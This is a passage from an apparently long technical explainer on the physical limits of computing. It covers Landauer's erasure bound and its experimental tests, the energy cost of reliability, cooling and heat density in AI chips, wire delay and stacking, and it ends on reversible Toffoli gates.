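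For states that are not equally likely, the entropy is −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each state and Σ sums over all the states. If the four possible pairs of inputs to an AND gate are equally likely, their entropy is k ln 4, or 1.386 k. The output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 the rest, so its entropy is 0.562 k. The difference of 0.824 k has to go into the surroundings. Landauer got 1.18 k for the same example, an error that DeBenedictis and colleagues say others later corrected.

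| Operation, with inputs discarded | Entropy before | Entropy after | Least heat | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0.693 k | 0.693 k | 0 | 0 |
| Reset one unknown bit | 0.693 k | 0 | 0.693 kT | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| XOR (outputs 1 if the inputs differ) | 1.386 k | 0.693 k | 0.693 kT | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| AND | 1.386 k | 0.562 k | 0.824 kT | 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ J |

The zero for NOT is only a minimum, and a CMOS inverter still releases heat whenever it discharges its wire.

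The minimum energy also depends on what information the machine keeps. If it keeps one of the two inputs to an XOR, the other can be computed from the output, so no information is lost. Landauer showed that a three-input, three-output device can perform AND reversibly by keeping its inputs. He thought such a machine would fill up with intermediate results and be impractical, but later work on reversible computing found ways to clear them.

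The limit is kT ln 2 per bit lost, though people often quote it as kT ln 2 per operation. DeBenedictis and colleagues show how much this can matter with an artificial synapse, a memory cell that changes only when both of its input wires carry the same signal. In their example, the cell receives a value to store in one step out of a hundred, and only one in a hundred of those values differs from what it already holds. Its least heat is about 0.0006 kT per step, more than a thousand times below the AND gate's, because it rarely destroys information. A magnetic core would suit such a cell because a core releases almost no heat unless it flips.

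### Measuring the heat of one erasure

No ordinary thermometer could detect 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jun and colleagues say two advances made the experiments possible. Physicists learned to calculate the heat a small particle releases from its path and the forces on it, and learned to create almost any pattern of forces around the particle.

A group in Lyon published the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. Their bit was a silica bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, which created two wells with a barrier between them. At full power the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser to lower the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved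 the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat by multiplying the drag force by the bead's movement.

They repeated this a few hundred times at each of several speeds. The average heat fell as the erasure got slower, and a fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. The uncertainty on each point was 0.15 kT.

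The design had weaknesses. No more than about 95% of runs ended with the bead in the correct well, since it could escape while the barrier was rising. The reported heat also covers only the successful runs. In the slowest test, in which the push lasted 40 seconds, that figure was 0.59 kT, which looks like a violation of the limit. But only about 80% of those runs succeeded, and an unreliable erasure has a lower minimum:

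Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

where p is now the chance of success. At 80% this is 0.19 kT, and the average over all the runs, including the failures, was 0.26 kT. At 99% the minimum is 0.64 kT. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, later measured heat against error rate in a micromechanical device and also got values close to the theoretical minimum.

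Jun and colleagues built a trap that could erase the bit completely. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nm across, calculated the force that two wells would exert on it at that position, and applied the force with electrodes. The barrier between the wells was 13 kT high, enough to prevent accidental crossings. The work needed to erase the bit, extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the wells. The particle ended up on either side at random, so it had two possible states both before and after, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is the clearest evidence that the heat comes from losing a state and not from handling the particle. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a similar result for electrical signals, where an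 operation that erased nothing on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released 0.01 kT.

The limit applies only to the average over many runs. In both bead experiments, single runs sometimes released less heat than the limit, and a few took heat from the water, because a random kick pushed the bead the right way.

Real memory devices are further from the ideal. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used flat magnets less than 100 nm across, each of which can point up or down. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second pushed each magnet into the chosen one. To find the energy lost, they reflected a laser from about 10,000 magnets at a time and measured how their magnetisation lagged behind the fields. The loss averaged 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules over five runs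 at 300 K, or about 1.45 kT.

Hong and colleagues got 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules from all their runs between 300 and 400 K, which is within two standard deviations of the limit, as they report, but their room-temperature average is slightly more than two standard deviations too high. They attribute most of the excess to magnets that were misaligned by about a degree. Run-to-run variation hid any change with temperature, so the experiment supports the size of the limit at room temperature but doesn't test whether the limit is proportional to T.

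Two other groups have tested quantum versions of the principle. In *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2018) stored a bit in two energy levels of a single trapped calcium ion. The ion's own vibration served as the surroundings that absorbed the heat, at temperatures measured in millionths of a kelvin. A 33-microsecond laser pulse moved the ion to its lower level and passed energy to the vibration. The heat always exceeded kT times the ion's drop in entropy, and the excess grew at lower temperatures. One reason is that the vibration can absorb energy only in whole quanta. At 18 millionths of a kelvin a quantum is 2.7 kT, and the vibration should gain a little under half of one on average, or about 1.2 kT. The other reason is that absorbing heat noticeably changes so small a system. An equation with two extra terms for these effects matched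 the measurements, though the group estimated one of the terms indirectly.

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, held thousands of ultracold rubidium atoms in two thin clouds side by side, each 49 micrometres long. They cut the link between the clouds by raising a barrier in about 2 milliseconds. They then treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, and followed the exchange of entropy and energy for up to 65 milliseconds. The results agreed with quantum field theory, and a general equation linking entropy and energy held. Very little energy moved, and almost all of the change was in entropy and in the correlations between the two parts. The experiment supports the theory behind Landauer's principle, but it did not erase a bit and reveals little about the energy needed to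 reset a memory.

| Experiment | What held the bit | Result (limit 0.69 kT) | Time for one erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | 2-micrometre bead in a laser trap | 0.72 kT, extrapolated from points with ±0.15 kT | 7 to 42 seconds |
| Jun and colleagues | 200 nm particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, extrapolated | from about 7 seconds |
| Hong and colleagues | magnet under 100 nm across | 1.45 ± 0.35 kT at 300 K | 20 minutes for a full sweep of the field |
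| Yan and colleagues | two levels of one calcium ion | above the limit | 33 microseconds |

These experiments show that erasing a single bit can come close to the limit when done slowly. The ion was faster, but its 33 microseconds is still tens of thousands of clock cycles on an H100. None of the devices passed its result to another switch, as a logic gate must. The figures also leave out the energy used by the equipment. The Lyon laser emitted at least 15 milliwatts, so a 40-second erasure used about 0.6 joules of light, or 2 × 10²⁰ times kT ln 2. Hong and colleagues leave out the energy used to create the magnetic fields, and say that any practical magnetic device would have to use some.

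### The extra heat of a fast erasure

Friction makes a quick erasure release more heat than a slow one. The drag on a bead in water is proportional to its speed, so moving it a distance d in time τ takes a force of γd/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient. The heat from friction is force times distance, or γd²/τ, so halving the time doubles it.

Bérut and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. Their fitted curve is

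Q = kT ln 2 + (8.15 kT·s)/τ

A 5-second push therefore releases about 2.3 kT of heat, and getting within 1% of the limit would take nearly 20 minutes. Estimating γd², where γ is the bead's drag coefficient and d is the distance between its wells, gives about 5 kT·s, so drag explains most of the heat above the limit.

Jun and colleagues found the same dependence on time. The extra energy in their experiment was 1.39 kT times the ratio of the time the particle takes to diffuse between the wells to the time of the erasure. Diffusion took about 15 seconds in their trap, because the wells were 5 micrometres apart. This formula makes it easier to compare other devices. Drag on a sphere is proportional to its radius, so shrinking the Lyon bead and its trap a thousandfold would cut γd² a billionfold. A bit stored in a bead 2 nm across could then in principle be erased in a nanosecond using about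 8 kT more than the limit.

An electron diffuses 10 nm through silicon in well under a trillionth of a second. If the same formula held, friction would add less than a thousandth of kT to the energy needed to erase a one-electron bit in a nanosecond. Friction on the electrons therefore uses little energy compared with charging and draining the wires.

The quantum relation between energy and time adds little to the minimum energy. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, written in the 1990s, gives a minimum of 0.004 eV, or about 0.16 kT, for a switch that changes state in one picosecond. The minimum for a one-nanosecond switch is a thousand times smaller.

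A real transistor can't approach the limit by running more slowly, because it leaks current all the time. At the leakage in Ho and colleagues' example, it loses 10⁻¹⁶ joules every 15 nanoseconds, as much as an efficient logic gate uses to switch. As the clock slows, each operation produces less heat from moving charge but more from leakage, so some intermediate speed wastes the least energy. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026), a preprint, calculates that this speed is 2.36 GHz for a model of a stacked AI chip that no one has built, so the figure is only an illustration.

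### How much reliability costs

A barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time, which is useless for computing. The number of errors to expect from a higher barrier is exp(−E/kT) multiplied by the number of attempts to cross it. Keeping this to about one error requires

E = kT ln N

where N is the number of attempts.

The Lyon bead follows the exponential rule closely. Bérut and colleagues put its holding time at about 10 seconds behind a barrier of 2.2 kT and about 3,000 seconds behind one of 8 kT. The rule predicts a 330-fold increase for the extra 5.8 kT, close to the 300-fold difference they give.

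A chip with 10¹¹ switches running at 1 GHz for a year has N = 10¹¹ × 10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁷, counting one attempt per switch in each clock cycle. The natural logarithm of N is 63.3, so the barrier must be about 63 kT high, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is roughly 90 times the Landauer limit.

| Allow about one error in | Attempts | Barrier | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one switch at 1 GHz for a second | 10⁹ | 21 kT | 30 |
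| 10¹¹ switches for a second | 10²⁰ | 46 kT | 66 |
| 10¹¹ switches for a year | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 63 kT | 91 |
| 100,000 such chips for a year | 3.2 × 10³² | 75 kT | 108 |

The required energy changes little with the assumed error rate or the number of chances for an error, because it depends on them logarithmically. If a thermal error could occur once every 0.04 picoseconds instead of once per clock cycle, the single chip would need about 74 kT. Tolerating a million times as many errors would lower the energy by only 14 kT.

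For one electron, 63 kT is 1.6 eV, but a 0.65-volt supply can give an electron only 0.65 eV, or 25 kT. Chips work anyway because about 1,900 electrons represent each bit, and an error happens only if enough of them move together to change the voltage on a wire. If a gate misreads the wire when its voltage drifts halfway from one value to the other, that drift takes a quarter of the energy stored in the wire, because energy depends on the square of the voltage. The stored energy must then be about four times 63 kT, or 250 kT, which is 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The lowest figure for a present logic gate is about 100 times higher.

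Each gate must also output a full 0 or 1 even if its input is slightly off, or small errors would build up from one gate to the next. Landauer thought that a computer's heat served this purpose, since it removes the unwanted details of a signal's history. The National Academies calculate that a CMOS inverter can restore signals only if its supply voltage is at least 2 to 4 kT per electron charge, or 50 to 100 millivolts. With the same wires, cutting the supply from 0.65 to 0.1 volts would reduce the 10⁻¹⁶ joules to 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸, about 570 kT, but leakage prevents this.

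A reliable bit can be erased without releasing its whole barrier energy as heat. Jun and colleagues used 0.71 kT to erase a bit held by a 13 kT barrier, because they lowered the barrier before moving the particle and raised it again afterwards, slowly enough to recover the energy. The 63 kT is therefore a practical minimum, not a physical limit, for switches that discard their signal energy each time, as CMOS does. DeBenedictis and colleagues estimated in 2016 that computers used 100 to 10,000 times the thermodynamic limit of about kT per operation. At the low end of that range, the 63 kT needed for reliability would account for most of the gap.

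### Why cooling the chip does not beat the limit

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip could release less heat for each bit it erases. At 4 K, the limit, kT ln 2, is 75 times smaller than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to do work to move that heat from the chip to the warmer surroundings.

The second law sets the least work a refrigerator can use to cool a chip. Heat Q that leaves a chip at temperature T carries entropy Q/T. The refrigerator must deliver at least that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T₀, so it must release at least QT₀/T of heat there. Its work is the difference between the heat it releases and Q. If Q is kT ln 2, the heat released is at least kT₀ ln 2, whatever the chip's temperature.

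| Chip temperature | Least heat per erasure | Least refrigerator work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 77 K | 0.74 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.13 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 4 K | 0.04 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |

The barrier needed for reliability is also a multiple of kT, so cooling doesn't lower the total energy there either. Real refrigerators use several times the minimum possible work, so the total for a cold chip is higher. Potapov estimates that keeping a machine within thousandths of a degree of absolute zero takes far more than a thousand times as much power as the heat removed. Markov (2014), in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, concludes that superconducting circuits that release less than kT ln 2 per operation at very low temperatures are no more practical than other refrigerated circuits.

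Cooling might still help chips that use thousands of times the limit, because transistors switch off more sharply when cold. The smallest change in gate voltage that can cut the current tenfold falls from 60 millivolts at room temperature to about 15 at 77 K, so designers could lower the supply voltage without more leakage. With a perfect refrigerator, each joule released at 77 K would require 3.9 joules in total, including the energy for cooling. The chip would then use as much energy as it did uncooled if its supply fell from 0.65 to about 0.33 volts. With a refrigerator a third as efficient, the supply would have to fall to about 0.21 volts.

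The limit is lower where the surroundings are colder. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat to a sky at about 3 K without a refrigerator. But the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator at 30 K would emit 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300 K. Each erasure at the limit would release only ten times less heat, so the computer would need 1,000 times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

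## How densely can switches be packed before heat and wiring stop them?

The heat that a square centimetre of chip releases each second is the number of switches on it, multiplied by the energy each dissipates per switching and by the switching rate. A single switch near the Landauer limit releases almost no heat, but such switches would vaporise the chip if they were packed as tightly as tunnelling allows and run as fast as quantum mechanics allows.

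### Heat at the smallest size

The smallest electron switch in Zhirnov and colleagues' model is about 1.5 nm on a side, so roughly 5 × 10¹³ of them fit on a square centimetre. Each spends kT ln 2 and needs about 0.04 picoseconds to switch, which allows 2.72 × 10¹³ switchings per second. With the unrounded density of 4.7 × 10¹³, the heat is

4.7 × 10¹³ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J × 2.72 × 10¹³ per second ≈ 3.7 million watts per cm²

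Zhirnov and colleagues' figure of 5 to 10 million watts per cm² is higher because they also allow for tunnelling, which requires a higher barrier. The higher barrier also permits faster switching, so the total is about 5.2 million at a width of 1.5 nm. They give about 100 watts per cm² for the filament of a light bulb and roughly 6,000 for the surface of the Sun. A surface would have to be at about 28,000 K to radiate 3.7 million.

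In the model, the density and top speed of the switches are both proportional to the energy E used per switch, so the heat per unit area is 2mE³/ħ³, where m is the electron's mass. Doubling the energy multiplies the heat by eight.

Lent, Liu and Lu (2006) consider a less extreme case in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*. They imagine molecular devices that each occupy one square nanometre, or 10¹⁴ per cm², with one electron in each dropping through 0.1 volts every clock cycle. That releases 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per device and 1.6 microjoules per cm² per cycle. At their clock rate of 100 GHz, the total is 160 kilowatts per cm². Even this assumes a low energy per device, since 0.1 eV is only about 4 kT. If each device dissipated the 63 kT per cycle that a chip needs to run for a year without a thermal error, the heat would be 2,600 kilowatts per cm².

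Lent and colleagues don't accept 1.5 nm as a minimum size. They argue that the formula behind it counts all of the electron's energy as kinetic and so leaves out the barrier that makes the device a switch. A switch works as before if the distance between its two wells is halved and its barrier is made four times as high. This can continue until the size of atoms prevents it, because barriers can only be built from atoms and their bonds. Chemists have already made molecules that hold a bit by moving a charge about 0.6 nm. The objection is sound and consistent with the finding that a higher barrier can be narrower. It also makes heat the tighter limit, because it allows more switches per square centimetre.

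### How much heat can leave a chip

Nvidia's Rubin is one of the hottest AI chips now entering production. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts its rated power at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8, or roughly 144 watts per cm² over about 16 cm² of silicon. The true average is somewhat lower, because the rating probably also covers the memory beside the silicon. Parts of the chip run much hotter than the average. According to Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling*, Frore rates one of its cold plates (metal blocks with liquid running through them) at 600 watts per cm² over a chip's hottest spot. That figure comes from the vendor's own demonstration, not an independent test.

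*Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the ceiling at about 150 watts per cm² for air cooling and about 790 for microchannel cooling, which pumps liquid through fine grooves. The second figure probably comes from an experiment that Tuckerman and Pease published in 1981, in which water flowing through grooves in silicon removed exactly 790 watts per cm². Zhirnov and colleagues, who cite that experiment, took about 1,000 watts per cm² as the ultimate limit for this kind of cooling.

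Recent experiments have passed that limit. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026) describes a silicon test chip, cooled by room-temperature water, that released more than 2,000 watts per cm² and stayed below 100 °C. Its cooler uses a manifold, a layer of supply and return ducts that feeds each groove at many points. Water then crosses only a short stretch of hot groove, which takes less pressure and keeps the temperature more even. At 1,180 watts per cm², the cooler removed 106,000 times as much power as its pumping used. The highest figure is 3,000 watts per cm², which Babar (2025) reports in *Next-Gen Cooling* for a three-layer cooler from a group at Peking University that used 0.9 watts per cm² for pumping.

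| | Watts per cm² |
|---|---|
| Light-bulb filament | about 100 |
| Rubin, average | about 144 |
| Air cooling, practical limit | about 150 |
| Water in silicon grooves, 1981 | 790 |
| Best laboratory cooler | 3,000 |
| Surface of the Sun | about 6,000 |
| Molecular devices at 100 GHz and 0.1 eV | 160,000 |
| Smallest, fastest switches at kT ln 2 | 3,700,000 |

The molecular devices would release over 1,000 times as much heat per unit area as Rubin and about 50 times as much as the best cooler can remove.

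A working data centre can't match the laboratory coolers. The heat a coolant removes is proportional to the temperature difference between it and the chip. The test chip was almost 80 degrees hotter than its coolant. Rubin racks use liquid at 45 °C so that operators can do without chillers, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A chip at 100 °C would be about 55 degrees hotter than that liquid, and the cooler that handled 2,000 watts per cm² would then handle about 1,400. Test chips also tend to heat evenly across their surface, while processors have hot spots.

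Microfluidic cooling is moving towards products. Hickman reports in *Microsoft successfully develops new microfluidic chip cooling system* that Microsoft etched channels into the back of a chip, which removed heat up to three times better than cold plates. For now, cooling is a binding constraint on the performance that AI chips can sustain, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). A chip that gets too hot lowers its own clock rate and voltage.

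### The trade-off between density, speed and energy

Zhirnov and colleagues express the constraint in one line:

n × f × E ≤ Q

Here n is the number of switches per unit of area, f is the average number of times each switch changes state per second, E is the energy it releases each time, and Q is the heat that cooling can remove from that area. If a tenth of the switches change state in each clock cycle, f is a tenth of the clock rate.

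The table gives results for Q = 1,000 watts per cm², about seven times Rubin's average and well within what laboratory coolers have achieved. The first two assume 10¹⁴ switches per cm², or one per square nanometre.

| Energy per switching | Highest average rate per switch | Share that can switch in each cycle of a 1 GHz clock | Highest density if every switch changes at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 | 3.5 GHz | all | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ per cm² |
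| 0.1 eV | 620 MHz | 62% | 6.2 × 10¹³ per cm² |
| 63 kT | 38 MHz | 3.8% | 3.8 × 10¹² per cm² |
| 10⁻¹⁶ J (efficient gate today) | 100 kHz | 0.01% | 10¹⁰ per cm² |

With today's switching energy, a chip of atomic density would have to leave 99.99% of its switches idle in each cycle or run about 10,000 times slower than present chips. If each switching event released 63 kT, the chip could use about one switch in 26 at 1 GHz. To run every switch at that speed, each event would have to release less than 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 2.4 kT. A switch that discards its signal energy can't work reliably with so little, so the chip would have to recover most of that energy.

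The bottom right entry, 10¹⁰ switches per cm², is almost exactly the density of the H100. The H100 stays within the limit because only about a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. With that fraction switching at its 1.83 GHz clock, the formula gives about 180 watts per cm². This is probably too high, since the 10⁻¹⁶ joules is for a logic gate, which contains several transistors, but it is the right order of magnitude for a current AI chip.

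Dividing the formula by E shows that the number of switchings per second on each square centimetre, n × f, cannot exceed Q/E, a limit that doesn't depend on density. Once heat is the limit, packing in more switches doesn't by itself let a chip do more work. Chips had gained density and speed together for 30 years, but Zhirnov and colleagues concluded in 2003 that they would have to trade one against the other.

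The same paper argues that using many slow switches in parallel would not get round this, because the extra switches also add heat. This assumes that E stays fixed, but a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, which reduces E. Markov reports that circuits running near or below the voltage at which transistors turn on may use a hundred times less energy. Leakage limits how much energy can be saved this way.

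Chips ran into the heat limit soon after Zhirnov and colleagues' paper. For decades, as transistors shrank, their power use fell in proportion to their area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed roughly constant. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, when Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Markov notes that the industry roadmap had forecast 10 GHz processors by the "45 nm" node, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Engineers call the parts of a chip that must stay switched off to limit heat "dark silicon", and Markov repeated a forecast that it would soon cover 99% of a chip.

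### Why stacking makes the heat worse

Stacking layers adds switches without adding outer surface. A cube one centimetre on a side with one switch in every cubic nanometre would hold 10²¹ switches, and its six faces could shed 6,000 watts at 1,000 watts per cm². Each switch could dissipate 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts, enough to switch 23 times a second at 63 kT per switching operation. A cube twice as wide would have eight times as many switches but only four times the surface, so each switch would run at half that rate.

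Coolant can flow through channels inside the cube, but the channels take space from the switches. Zhirnov and colleagues mention a theoretical estimate that a three-dimensional system could remove up to 10 kilowatts per cm², but note that heat from the added circuits offsets the gain.

Temperature inside a stack rises faster than the number of layers. Heat leaves mainly through a heat sink on top, so heat from the bottom layer has to pass through every layer above it. If each of N layers releases q watts per unit of area, and each bond between layers has thermal resistance r, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

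ΔT = r × q × N(N − 1)/2

*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) models a bond 13 micrometres thick that conducts 3.6 watts per metre per degree, which gives a thermal resistance r of 0.036 °C per W/cm². If each layer releases 100 W/cm², the bonds alone create a temperature difference across the stack of 3.6 °C for two layers, 22 °C for four and 162 °C for ten. A thinner bond would lower every figure, but the difference would still rise roughly with the square of the number of layers.

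In one comparison in *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025), thinning the layers of a stack made a hot spot about 50 °C hotter at the same power density, because a thin layer gives heat less room to spread sideways. Very thin silicon also conducts heat less well, because the atomic vibrations that carry heat scatter off its surfaces (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs*, 2026). Even an atomically clean boundary between two materials resists the flow of heat. Hot transistors leak more current, which heats them further, and in extreme cases the temperature rises uncontrollably.

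The layout of the stack also matters because two busy circuits placed one above the other heat the same spot. *CLIP-3D* (2026) finds that peak temperature depends as much on each block's layer as on its power draw.

Memory is easier to stack than logic, and AI chips need a lot of it nearby. Chen and colleagues at imec simulated memory stacked directly on a large AI processor and found a peak temperature of 121.7 °C. Turning the memory chips on edge and putting strips of silicon between them to carry heat upwards lowered the peak to 103.4 °C with the same amount of memory. Copper or diamond strips, which conduct heat better, lowered the peak by tens of degrees more. Taller stacks were hotter in every case. Doubling the memory in a 5 mm stack with copper strips raised the peak from 100.2 to 118.7 °C but barely shortened the simulated time for one step of training a language model, because the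 processor's arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

The opposite approach is to limit the logic chip's power. *Stratum* (2025), a design for running AI models with memory stacked on a logic chip, holds that chip to about 45 watts so that the memory stays at a safe temperature.

Most of what made stacked memory succeed doesn't carry over to logic. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) points out that memory consists of identical cells in regular rows, releases little heat and can work around bad cells. Logic circuits have irregular connections and dense switching, and manufacturers can repair few of their defects. IBM's nanostack has two layers of transistors, and these differences suggest that each further layer will be harder to add.

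### Why wires do not shrink in proportion

A chip also has to connect its switches. A wire of length L, width w and height h has resistance ρL/(wh), where ρ is the metal's resistivity. Its capacitance per unit of length depends mainly on the proportions of the wire and the gaps beside it, so it hardly changes when they all shrink together. A signal takes roughly ½RC to travel along a plain wire, where R and C are the wire's total resistance and capacitance.

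If engineers halve every dimension of a short wire between neighbouring transistors, its resistance doubles and its capacitance halves, so its delay stays the same while the transistors get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip keeps its length, so halving its width and height makes its resistance and delay four times as large.

The nanostack's wires repeat every 16 to 18 nm, which implies a width of about 8 nm. A copper wire 8 nm wide and 16 nm high would have a resistance of about 130 ohms per micrometre if it conducted as well as a thick wire. With a typical capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, a signal would take about 0.013 picoseconds to travel one micrometre, 130 picoseconds for 100 micrometres and 13 nanoseconds for a millimetre, or 24 cycles of the H100's clock. Actual delays are longer because electrons in copper normally travel about 40 nm between collisions, so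 in an 8 nm wire they keep hitting the walls, which makes the resistance several times higher.

Making a thin wire 32 times as wide and as high cuts its resistance about a thousandfold and its delay over a millimetre to about 13 picoseconds, but it then takes up the width of 32 thin wires. Markov writes that copper wires can be fast or dense but not both. In 2000, chips had four layers of wiring with equal spacing, and by 2014 they had up to 16, with some wires 32 times as thick as others.

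Designers also break long wires into segments with repeaters, which are logic gates that only strengthen the signal. The delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length rather than the square of its length. Markov estimated in 2014 that repeaters made up 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips, and that wires and repeaters used 30% to 60% of the energy.

Shrinking a wire's cross-section doesn't reduce the energy needed to send a signal a given distance. At 0.65 volts, one micrometre of wire stores about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 15,000 times the Landauer limit, however small the switches at its ends. Packing switches closer together still helps a chip limited by heat, because it shortens the wires between them and so lowers the energy needed to send each signal.

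Contacts, where metal wires meet the silicon, have a similar problem because their resistance is inversely proportional to their area. Good silicon contacts have a resistance of around 10⁻⁹ ohms for an area of one square centimetre. A contact 15 nm square has about 440 ohms, and a contact one nanometre square, the size that atomic density would require, has about 100,000 ohms. Charging a micrometre of wire through the smaller contact would take about 20 picoseconds, hundreds of times longer than the switch's minimum switching time.

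A chip's wires must also carry its power. A 2,300-watt chip supplied at 0.65 volts would draw about 3,500 amperes. Song and colleagues describe how Intel, TSMC and Samsung now put some of the power wiring on the back of the wafer, where there is room for wider wires that lose less voltage. This also leaves more space for signal wires on the front.

### Signal delay in a large machine

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 cm in a nanosecond. At 5 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, enough time for light to travel 6 cm in empty space and about half that in the insulation around a chip's wires. Signals in real wires are slower still, and Markov notes that one cycle is far too short for a signal to cross an entire chip.

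A machine of many chips needs enough outer surface to shed its heat, which limits how compact it can be. For example, 100,000 chips of 2,300 watts each release 230 megawatts. At 1,000 watts per cm², removing this heat takes at least 23 square metres of outer surface, the surface of a cube about 2 metres wide. Light crosses the cube in 6.5 nanoseconds, or about 12 cycles of an H100's clock. The cube's width grows with the square root of its power, so quadrupling the power doubles the minimum delay.

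Data centres are far less compact than this because they need space for cooling, power supplies and people. A signal takes 1.5 microseconds, or about 2,700 clock cycles, to cross 300 metres of optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Delay also limits how much a computation can gain from more processors. Markov highlights a 1988 result by Fisher that quantifies this limit. If a computation takes t steps, only processors close enough for their signals to arrive within t steps can affect the answer. On a flat machine, the number of such processors is proportional to t², and each performs at most t steps, so the total work is at most proportional to t³. The time must therefore grow at least as fast as the cube root of the work, or the fourth root in a three-dimensional machine. Ignoring constant factors, 10²⁴ steps of work would take at least 10⁸ time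 steps on a flat machine and 10⁶ on a three-dimensional one.

A solid machine reaches the second figure only if it can keep adding layers, which heat prevents. The limit also doesn't apply to work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering separate users' requests to an AI model.

### Whether engineering limits come before fundamental ones

Markov uses cases like these to argue that limits derived from basic physics are usually too loose to matter to a computer designer. Extensions of the quantum and gravitational bounds on computation would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, to continue for another 150 or 600 years. In 2014 the industry consensus expected it to last only another 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. He considers Fisher's bound one of the few fundamental limits that are reasonably tight, because communication already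 limits many parallel programs.

Markov also stresses that engineering limits are less permanent. In theory, light with a wavelength of 193 nm shouldn't print features smaller than about 69 nm, but manufacturers used it down to the "14 nm" node by distorting the printing masks to cancel the blur. They have since adopted extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

Later work has weakened some of the other obstacles. The 2001 roadmap projected 93 watts per cm² for 2016 and listed it as a problem with no known solution, but Rubin averages about 50% more with liquid cooling. Markov expected chips with two or three layers to mainly improve manufacturing yield and connections to the outside, and stacked logic to suffer from congested wiring. IBM's nanostack, if it reaches production, would gain density by stacking the logic itself. Markov's account of wires remains more accurate. Moving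 power delivery to the back of the chip and stacking circuits make wires shorter or less crowded, but neither changes how resistance grows as a wire gets thinner.

Better cooling can raise the ceiling on switchings per second only modestly compared with reducing the energy of each switching. Going from Rubin's average to the best laboratory cooler would multiply Q, and therefore the ceiling, by about 20. Reducing the switching energy from 10⁻¹⁶ joules to 63 kT would multiply the ceiling by nearly 400, without any more heat to remove.

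## Can a computer avoid paying for erasure?

The Landauer limit of kT ln 2 applies only when a machine loses information. A reliable signal takes much more energy than this, but that energy is lost only if the machine turns it into heat after each use. A computer could in principle avoid both losses and use arbitrarily little energy if its logic never discarded a bit and its circuits returned each wire's charge to the power supply.

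### Gates that can be undone

A reversible gate must have as many outputs as inputs (ACM Ubiquity, *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?*), which rules out an ordinary AND gate.

The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by keeping both inputs, A and B, in its output. It flips a third input, C, if A and B are both 1 and otherwise leaves C unchanged. If C starts at 0, the third output is A AND B.

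| Input (A, B, C) | Output (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

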